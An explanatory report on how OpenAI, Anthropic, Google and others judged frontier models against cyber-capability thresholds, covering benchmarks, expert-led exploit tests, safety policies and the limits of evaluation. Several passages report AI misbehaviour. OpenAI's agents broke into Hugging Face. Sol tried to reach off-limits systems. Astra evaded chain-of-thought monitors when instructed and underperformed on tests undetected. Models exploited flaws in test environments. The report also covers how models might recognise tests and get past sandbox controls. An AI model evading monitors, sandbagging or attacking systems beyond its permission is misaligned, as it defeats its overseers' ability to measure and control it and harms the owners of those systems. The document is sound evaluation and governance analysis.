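OpenAI used three automated tests as warning signs for High, and each scores success differently. In the capture-the-flag test, a model gets credit for a puzzle if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so the score measures its best performance. In CVE-Bench, the model has to find and exploit flaws in web applications without the source code or a description of the flaws. Its score is the average over single attempts, so it measures consistency. The internal cyber range tests whole attacks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries.

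Capture-the-flag scores rose fastest in 2025. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed the four older cyber range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI still judged the newer model's capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench results too low for a High rating.

Much of the capture-the-flag gain probably came from compaction, which lets a model condense its earlier work and continue when it runs out of room for more text. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fill that room up to ten times in one attempt. Irregular didn't make full use of compaction and found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI and Irregular reached very different conclusions about progress over the same three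 months, and a likely reason is the difference in their scaffolds, the software used to run the model.

Although the verdict was "below High", OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. It also suggested looking for kinds of cyber harm beyond the two in the framework.

In December OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was still not consistent enough. It reasoned that an attacker running many operations must avoid even occasional mistakes, because they can lead to detection.

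Seven weeks later GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. It scored the same as its predecessor on the capture-the-flag test and 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI doesn't state the pass mark in its accounts of these models. If it kept the same mark from December to February, the mark was between 87% and 90%, and a difference of three attempts out of 102 put the models on opposite sides of it. Gradual improvement will eventually cross a pass mark by a small margin, so the change of category doesn't show a sudden gain in consistency.

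### What the internal range added

The range gave OpenAI better evidence of improvement. For the February assessment, the company added four harder scenarios to the 11 it had used in December.

| Model | Passed of the 11 earlier scenarios | Passed of the four new ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) |

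The rise from 53% to 80% looks large partly because GPT-5.2-Codex was a weak point of comparison. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model that OpenAI had also placed below High, had passed two of the scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed. On the 11 earlier scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's total of eight is slightly too high, because it passed one scenario through an unintended weakness in the test, which OpenAI then fixed.

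GPT-5.3-Codex had three successes that were new for an OpenAI model. In one scenario, it worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned, which earlier models had managed only with detailed hints. In another, it kept control of a machine over an unreliable connection. In the third, it found a flaw on its own that the designers had expected models to look up online. These results are more informative about the model than its CVE-Bench score, because earlier models couldn't achieve them.

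They don't show that it could do these things reliably, because a model that succeeds in a scenario 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries.

GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the scenario most relevant to a hardened target, in which the network's defences temporarily lock the model out if it sets off too many alarms. It initially passed by exploiting a mistake in the test environment, but failed after OpenAI fixed it.

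In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly worse on finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%) and about the same on avoiding detection (53% against 52%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had never treated as High, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, though Irregular ran the older models with a different scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

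All this suggests the model was near the High threshold rather than clearly past it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was accurate and had the same practical effect as a firm verdict. OpenAI trained the model to refuse destructive actions against other people's systems and monitored its prompts, tool use and answers. It sent some risky requests to a less capable model and kept a record of violations for each account. Logged-in users could use the model's hacking abilities by default, but those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity.

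### From Sol to Astra

In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. It never built a complete working exploit on its own, which OpenAI cited as evidence that Sol was below Critical. OpenAI also acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

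On August 6, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not make the same judgement about Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day, 29 days after publishing the system card in which it treated Sol as High.

Astra scored higher than Sol on all the automated hacking tests, but these scores alone could not establish that it had reached the Critical level. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a known flaw, while the Critical definition requires it to find unknown ones. OpenAI also gave numerical thresholds for the biology tests in the same system card but none for the hacking tests, so outsiders can't check whether any score was high enough.

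Sandbox Bench, which consists almost entirely of zero-days, is closer to the definition. It uses software inspired by what OpenAI runs in its internal systems. Astra broke four of the five programs that run code, five of the 14 that read files and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI notes that other barriers surround these programs, so its security does not depend on them alone. Still, the results are directly relevant to OpenAI's worry that a model could get past the company's controls.

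### The expert-led assessments

The most important evidence came from long tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it only for safety and to check the results, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a task.

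- **Browser.** Astra found several zero-days and built a working exploit that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours.
- **Operating system.** Within 12 hours, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened configuration and used one of them to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

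These results go well beyond Sol's, which did not include a complete browser exploit. The experts helped slightly by asking for a second attempt, but an attacker would have started with the public release. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI describes one success on each target and gives no success rate. It also doesn't report what the runs cost, so it is unclear how many attackers could afford to repeat them.

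Irregular tested Astra on a much wider range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34, and Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would have let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

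The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened", and OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. Together, the results show that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in many kinds of system and break at least two hardened ones. The definition requires a model to find and exploit zero-days in many kinds of hardened system, so OpenAI's verdict is reasonable but involves some extrapolation.

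When OpenAI announced the verdict, it printed the framework's wording of the threshold in full but also summarised it in softer terms. The summary replaced "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", and it left out the requirement to cover all severity levels. Astra meets the summary more clearly than it meets the framework's wording.

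At the time, OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned zero-days. Three months later, both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, starting from inside the network. This is the strongest published evidence for the other Critical condition, a new kind of complete attack on a hardened target.

### Irregular's tests across three verdicts

OpenAI replaced its own main tests between the High and Critical verdicts, but Irregular tested models before and after both verdicts. The table gives average success rates in three skills, and results on CyScenarioBench where OpenAI reported them.

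| Model | OpenAI's verdict | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 37% | 41% | 43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 79% | 80% | 49% | None solved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | 86% | 72% | 53% | None solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 solved |

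Irregular changed its mix of challenges and its test settings between rounds, so small differences in scores mean little. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, scored 79% on network attacks in December and 68% when Irregular ran it again for the February comparison. Among the larger changes, the biggest rise in the first two skills came before OpenAI first treated a model as High, and the jump in multi-stage attacks came afterwards.

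Astra did no better than GPT-5.3-Codex at avoiding detection, though it got the maximum score in the other two skills. Harder challenges could have hidden some improvement. If Astra really was no better, security teams that monitor their networks may still have a good chance of catching an attack by a Critical model. The framework's definition of Critical doesn't mention detection, so being weak at avoiding it would not have kept Astra below the threshold.

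### Paused work and a restricted release

Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the "cannot rule out" announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work.

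OpenAI continued some work on Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It then continued smaller-scale training but kept its largest planned run on hold. After August 7, it also paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and many of those projects were still paused on August 18. It is therefore impossible to separate the delay caused by the Critical finding from the delay that followed the break-in.

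The new rules required stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

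Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads the halt clause. The company had not yet made a firm Critical judgement when it continued the smaller-scale training, and by September 1 it had described detailed safeguards. But it described them in announcements about one model, while the framework calls for a standard that OpenAI could apply to any Critical model.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests in a test designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also scans for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Without these other protections, the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse would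 be a serious gap.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems without being told to. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time when its safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. OpenAI later added a warning that seeing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable, partly because models may detect that they are being tested.

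Monitoring is one of the main safeguards for Astra, the first Critical model, but it is a less certain protection than it was for Sol. It relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra behaved this way more often without such instructions.

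### How long each step took

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction that models would soon reach High (November 18, 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High (February 5, 2026) | 79 days, about 11 weeks |
| Last model below High (December 18, 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | 49 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Critical not ruled out for Astra (August 7, 2026) | 183 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Astra judged Critical (September 1, 2026) | 208 days |

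The November 2025 prediction was right. Axios noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, then rated its ChatGPT Agent as High the next month.

The 183-day interval is the best measure of the time between the two levels, because both of its endpoints are "cannot rule out" judgements. The 208-day interval starts with a precautionary judgement and ends with a firm one. OpenAI has not said when it became sure that a model was High, so nobody outside the company can calculate the interval between two firm judgements.

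At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold in 183 days. That is a modest increase for a move from "may be able to scale up familiar attacks" to "may pose a threat without precedent". Growth was probably faster, since the newest models were above AISI's trend. The two levels may also be closer in practice than their definitions suggest.

The time available to prepare for Critical was much shorter than the 183 days. OpenAI released a model it treated as High 11 weeks after publicly predicting that it would reach that level. It released Astra only 27 days after first announcing that Astra might be Critical.

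## Judgements by Anthropic, Google and other developers

Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking ability, but in April 2026 the company kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of how well it could hack. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, although it did about as well on several tests. Google has a threshold and a warning level below it, and its models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only the warning level. These outcomes depended more on how each company defines danger than on how its models performed, although Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

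### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Over that time, the policy's controls on hacking ability weakened, even as the company's models became better at hacking.

| Versions | In force from | Status of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Covered by a general, binding test for catastrophic misuse |
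| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 15, 2024 | Watched, with no threshold and no required safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 24, 2026 | No threshold |

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) gave cyber threats as an example of misuse. The policy required stronger protections for a model if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause training or delay a release if the protections were not ready.

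A model that was dangerous only for its hacking could therefore have triggered the policy, but Anthropic started with tests for biological weapons and left the cyber tests for later. *Responsible Scaling*, by the US think tank IAPS, notes that the model card for Claude 3 in 2024 included separate cyber tests, with their own threshold for the stronger protections.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced specific thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but put hacking on a separate list of abilities that needed more investigation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the hacking ability of concern as significantly enhancing or automating "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic did not yet know where to set a threshold, and thought defensive uses might make stronger protections unnecessary. It promised to consult experts,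 test its models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access.

Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold for chemical and biological weapons unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Hacking was on this list instead of having a threshold, so even a perfect score on hacking tests could not oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic kept testing for it anyway. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) covers tests ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks, and reports that Claude Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when something failed.

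Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. Hacking ability could count indirectly, for instance by making sabotage easier. But a model could greatly help criminals attack hospitals or power grids without crossing any of the four thresholds.

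The new version also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* contrasts this version with the original commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps some promises to delay development, but hacking ability alone can't trigger them. They apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only under certain conditions in the rest of the industry.

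Anthropic also changed its definition of a catastrophe. Version 3.4 of its policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars clearly met the 2023 definition but might not meet this one. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the policy does not cover all of its commitments.

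### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while hacking was still on the watch list. The company's policy required it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, but required no such decision about hacking. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish, and published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

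Mythos Preview came two months later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision not to release it generally to the model's "large increase in capabilities". *Overview*, part of a third-party summary of the card, says the reason was the model's hacking ability, not a requirement of the policy. The model solved every Cybench puzzle and scored 83% on CyberGym.

Those scores alone were a weak basis for the decision because both tests had limits. The model's performance on real software was a better reason. *Section 3* of the same summary reports that the model found zero-days in both open and proprietary programs and built working exploits for them with little human guidance.

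Bad behaviour was not the main reason either, since destructive actions in Anthropic's tests had fallen from 25% to 0.8% in two generations and resistance to misuse had more than doubled. Anthropic argued that the remaining failures mattered more because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails.

The decision was therefore at the company's own discretion. On April 2, five days before it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic added to its policy that it could pause development whether or not the policy required it. Anthropic described this as a clarification of version 3.0 and said it had always had that freedom. The access programme also closely resembled the limited access that Anthropic had promised to consider when hacking was on its watch list, which it had dropped six weeks earlier.

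Discretion let Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview without first proving that the model had crossed a line. But Anthropic's policy would also have allowed it to sell the model to everyone, and outsiders had no published standard for checking the decision or predicting when the limits would end. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card for a model it was not selling generally. The 244-page card made the evidence unusually open to scrutiny, but it did not provide a standard for judging the decision.

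Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. A developer can also gain publicity by calling its own model dangerous, but that is unlikely to be Anthropic's only reason, because it gave up general sales of its best model and put more than $100 million into the defensive programme. AISI's tests also support the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, though GPT-5.5 soon matched it on some of them.

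Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its system card described the model as the most capable at hacking that Anthropic had tested, far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as building exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not use this comparison to judge whether any of the models had reached a particular level of danger. It did make such judgements in the card for biological and chemical weapons, treating Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and judging it short of the higher one, though with less confidence than for earlier models.

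Version 3.4 took effect in July and still had no formal threshold for hacking, so there was none to apply to the later Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

### Google's threshold and the alert below it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has one for hacking, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

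Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. Judging it requires measuring what the model can do and estimating how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. To make such estimates, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how far AI could reduce that cost.

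Under this method, a model can be excellent at one skill and still be below the level. If an attack costs $1 million, of which $100,000 goes on writing an exploit, a model that writes the exploit for free saves the attackers only 10%. The model's help matters much more if a shortage of people who can write exploits had prevented the attack, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for such bottlenecks.

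Google then built tests around the stages of a cyberattack where AI could help most. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, describe how an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks led to a benchmark of 50 challenges. In April 2025 they judged that existing models alone were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities.

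Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. Because Google doesn't assess its models continuously, a model safely below the critical level at one assessment could be followed by one above it at the next. The alert is meant to warn Google before that happens.

How far below the level it must be depends on how fast ability is growing. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months and the company tests every $t$ months, the horizon grows between tests by a factor of

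$$2^{t/d}$$

If tests are six months apart and the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the alert should go off at no more than about 60% of the critical horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2.4 between tests, and the alert should go off at no more than about 41%. If a company kept its alert at 60% after growth had sped up to that rate, a model could go from just under the alert to the critical level in three and a half months, well before the next test.

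Google doesn't define its cyber level by time horizon, so these figures only illustrate the principle. The framework allows Google to test more often or move the alert if progress is too fast for the existing margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar margin. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. It dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science was not advanced enough to justify such a precise one.

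Once a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which is usually to add safeguards. If the model still seems far from that level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the threshold was too low, but if Google has misjudged the model, it removes a warning when it needs one.

### Verdicts on the Gemini models

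Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off Google's cyber alert, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google concluded that both were below the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports the same conclusion for Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored much higher, solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's original benchmark, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

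Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro credit for two challenges it had solved through unintended shortcuts, because experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Generous scoring suits an early warning, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm, but it makes the score of 11 out of 12 a poor measure of the model's reliability.

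Google based its verdict on a newer set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, though Google called these results preliminary. Outside testers found that the model worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Both findings are consistent with a model that had most of the individual skills but could not combine them.

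A score of zero is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, but it can't show how far below. The ability to combine skills can also develop quickly, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

Google makes precautionary designations too, and it has withdrawn one. At first it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it later concluded that the model had not.

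Google judged Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 by slightly different standards. In September 2025, between the two generations, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels. The new method gives more weight to expected real-world harm and less to ability in isolation. A model's ability could therefore rise considerably without bringing the model as much closer to a critical level.

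ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by a service that tracks company policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed the alert level but did not reach the critical level. The alert had been on since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whether a new model was much closer to danger than the last had to be judged from the harder challenges.

The public can also learn of Google's early warnings late. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing it. One governance expert called the report "meager". In April 2026 Google added lower formal levels for some risks, but not hacking, to catch harm that is significant but not severe.

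### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta and xAI were among the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of published safety policies. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks, but it is based on harmful outcomes, so a high test score matters only if Meta also concludes that the model would contribute enough to a particular kind of attack.

No leading Chinese developer was on METR's list. Researchers in China have published a risk framework that covers cyberattacks, but it doesn't commit companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek to anything. The most informative judgements of these companies' models come from the British and American testing institutes, which compare them with other models and do not apply a developer's threshold. Moonshot weakened the exploit-writing skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows that a company can respond to the risk without declaring that a model has crossed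 a threshold. But without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell how much weaker the skills had to be.

### Similar models, different treatment

Some models with similar measured ability received very different treatment.

| Model | Formal cyber verdict | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | General, with identity checks for frequent high-risk work |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None required | General |
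| GPT-5.5 | High | General |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None required | Selected partners |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Past the alert, below the critical level | General |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 are the clearest example of how developers' definitions differ. They came out in the same month and had almost the same time horizon in the Lyptus study. OpenAI had a High level for hacking ability and could not rule out that its model had reached it, while Anthropic had no level for hacking. If Anthropic had applied its rule for biological weapons to hacking, it would have had to show that Opus 4.6 was well below the threshold, which would have been difficult because the model had just found more than 500 serious flaws.

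The evidence on GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also differed. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, but only Mythos Preview built complete exploits in the main version of ExploitBench. Critics who rely on the benchmarks where the two models matched leave out exploit building, the skill in which they differed most.

ExploitBench came out five weeks after Anthropic's decision, so it can't have influenced that decision. But the result supports Anthropic's account of what its model could do. It also fits OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.5 as High and not Critical.

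Mythos Preview would almost certainly have counted as High under OpenAI's definition, because GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High with weaker results. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview would have counted as Critical. It could find zero-days and build exploits, but a Critical model must do this across many hardened systems without human intervention. Applying Google's definition would require an estimate of expected harm, which benchmark scores do not provide.

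Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the same verdict, they would not have released their models in the same way. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards but allows general access, while Anthropic chose to limit who could use Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also came first, and releasing the first model with a new ability gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Releasing a second such model may add little to what attackers can already do.

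The three companies' policies treat rivals' models differently. When deciding on a release, Google may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its current policy allows the argument, but the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve any decision to go ahead in which it plays a major part. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, so a rival's release does not change whether a model meets them.

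Gemini 3 Pro is harder to compare with rivals' models, because Google judged it on challenges for which it has published no rivals' scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month, on its own cyber range and also judged it to be below the company's threshold. Both judgements may have been right, but the published scores can't show which model was closer to being dangerous.

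## Why tests rarely settle the question, and whether to act anyway

To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer has to infer from test results what the model could do in a real attack. Those results are weak evidence, because a model can fail a test despite having the ability, or pass it without being dangerous outside the laboratory. Developers therefore often have to choose safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold. Acting early makes sense when the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm they might prevent, but some of those drawbacks fall on the people who defend computer systems.

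### What one test result is worth

Suppose that models past the threshold pass a test with probability $a$, and models below it pass with probability $b$. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is past the threshold by $a/b$. A failure multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is past the threshold. If 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass the test, a pass raises that chance to 44% and a failure lowers it to 8%. A pass changes the estimate little because half of the harmless models would pass too.

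A failure is this informative only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. With a poor scaffold or too few tokens, perhaps only 60% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would pass. A failure would then leave a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 8%. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because that would require models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

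### How a capable model can fail

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how easily a tester could wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task. OpenAI reports that the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. Irregular restarted it so that it would continue. Counting the first stop as a failure would have measured the model's persistence as much as its skill.

Even a generous token limit can make a test understate a model's ability. CAISI, the US testing institute, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult tasks after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. AISI's larger limit for single tasks is 50 million tokens, so it could stop a model too early.

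Sometimes the test itself is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI used two tests to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High level for AI self-improvement. In one, models had to diagnose problems that had delayed OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI later found that some of those problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so failing them was no evidence that a model lacked the ability.

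A verdict can also go out of date as training continues. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing a model before and after they add safeguards, and again as close to release as possible because late training can make the model more capable. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed such a gain. Models may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform, which would make a low score misleading.

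### How a harmless model can pass

Each test OpenAI used for its High level leaves out something a real attacker would face. Capture-the-flag puzzles have a prepared attack path and test technical skills in isolation. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less broadly useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. OpenAI's cyber range tests whole attacks, but it lacks the clutter of a network that people have used for years, so the best route is easier to spot.

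The range also has no defenders who could interrupt an attack, a weakness it shares with most other tests. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a benchmark built on real systems, but mentions alerts and monitoring that a model must avoid triggering only as a possible later addition. Irregular tests evasion separately, and on that measure Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra improved on Sol by much more in tests where nobody was trying to stop it.

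Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Irregular points out that the faulty code may not run in typical installations of the software, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. A model that reports hundreds of real flaws could still be unable to break into a particular company.

Saturation makes a pass less informative. Once nearly every new model passes a test, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 100% and their ratio is close to one, so another pass hardly changes the odds. Irregular points out that saturated tests are still useful for comparing smaller models and for detecting a loss of ability. When testers replace a saturated test, someone has to judge again what score on the new tasks would indicate danger.

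### What counts as "hardened", "reliable" or "many"

Better tests would not settle every case, because the thresholds depend on words that nobody has defined precisely. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table gives a selection:

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Protection of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws, and automate their exploitation | Not specified |
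| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network automatically | Best practice, such as full patching and extra login checks |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find critical zero-days and exploit them reliably before defenders can fix them | Popular, up-to-date software that follows best practice |
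| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Not specified |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help with exploiting major flaws, or let well-resourced experts carry out new strategies | "Hardened", for the experts' attacks only |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many systems, or carry out new kinds of complete attack | "Hardened" |

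The Forum also lists Anthropic's description of dangerous hacking ability as a capability threshold, although Anthropic's policy at the time required no safeguards for it.

The same test results can lead to different conclusions under these definitions. Astra probably meets Amazon's definition, because it has found new flaws in widely used software and exploited them without human direction, and Amazon doesn't require the target to be hardened. Meta's second definition requires reliable exploitation, and OpenAI reported only one success on each hardened target, which isn't enough to show reliability.

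The Forum names five abilities that could be strong signs of danger: planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It advises developers to ask whether a model does these things much better than existing tools, and to weigh the answers together. Most members' thresholds focus on help for low-skilled attackers. The Forum points out that these thresholds generally leave out expert, well-funded groups, which may gain less from AI but could do the most damage.

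Even a real attack did not settle whether a model had met OpenAI's definition of the Critical level. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, critics argued that at least one of the models involved must have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). One of the critics was Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. But he acknowledged that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that this might mean a flaw giving control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had met the definition.

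### Two findings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and Irregular reached conclusions about Astra that seem to conflict. OpenAI judged that the model met the Critical threshold. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers' use of it "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's conclusion rests mainly on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges. Each challenge specifies a real system, a goal such as reading a protected file, and a starting position. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or suggest a method of attack. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so solving one doesn't always require a zero-day. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge in advance.

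| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

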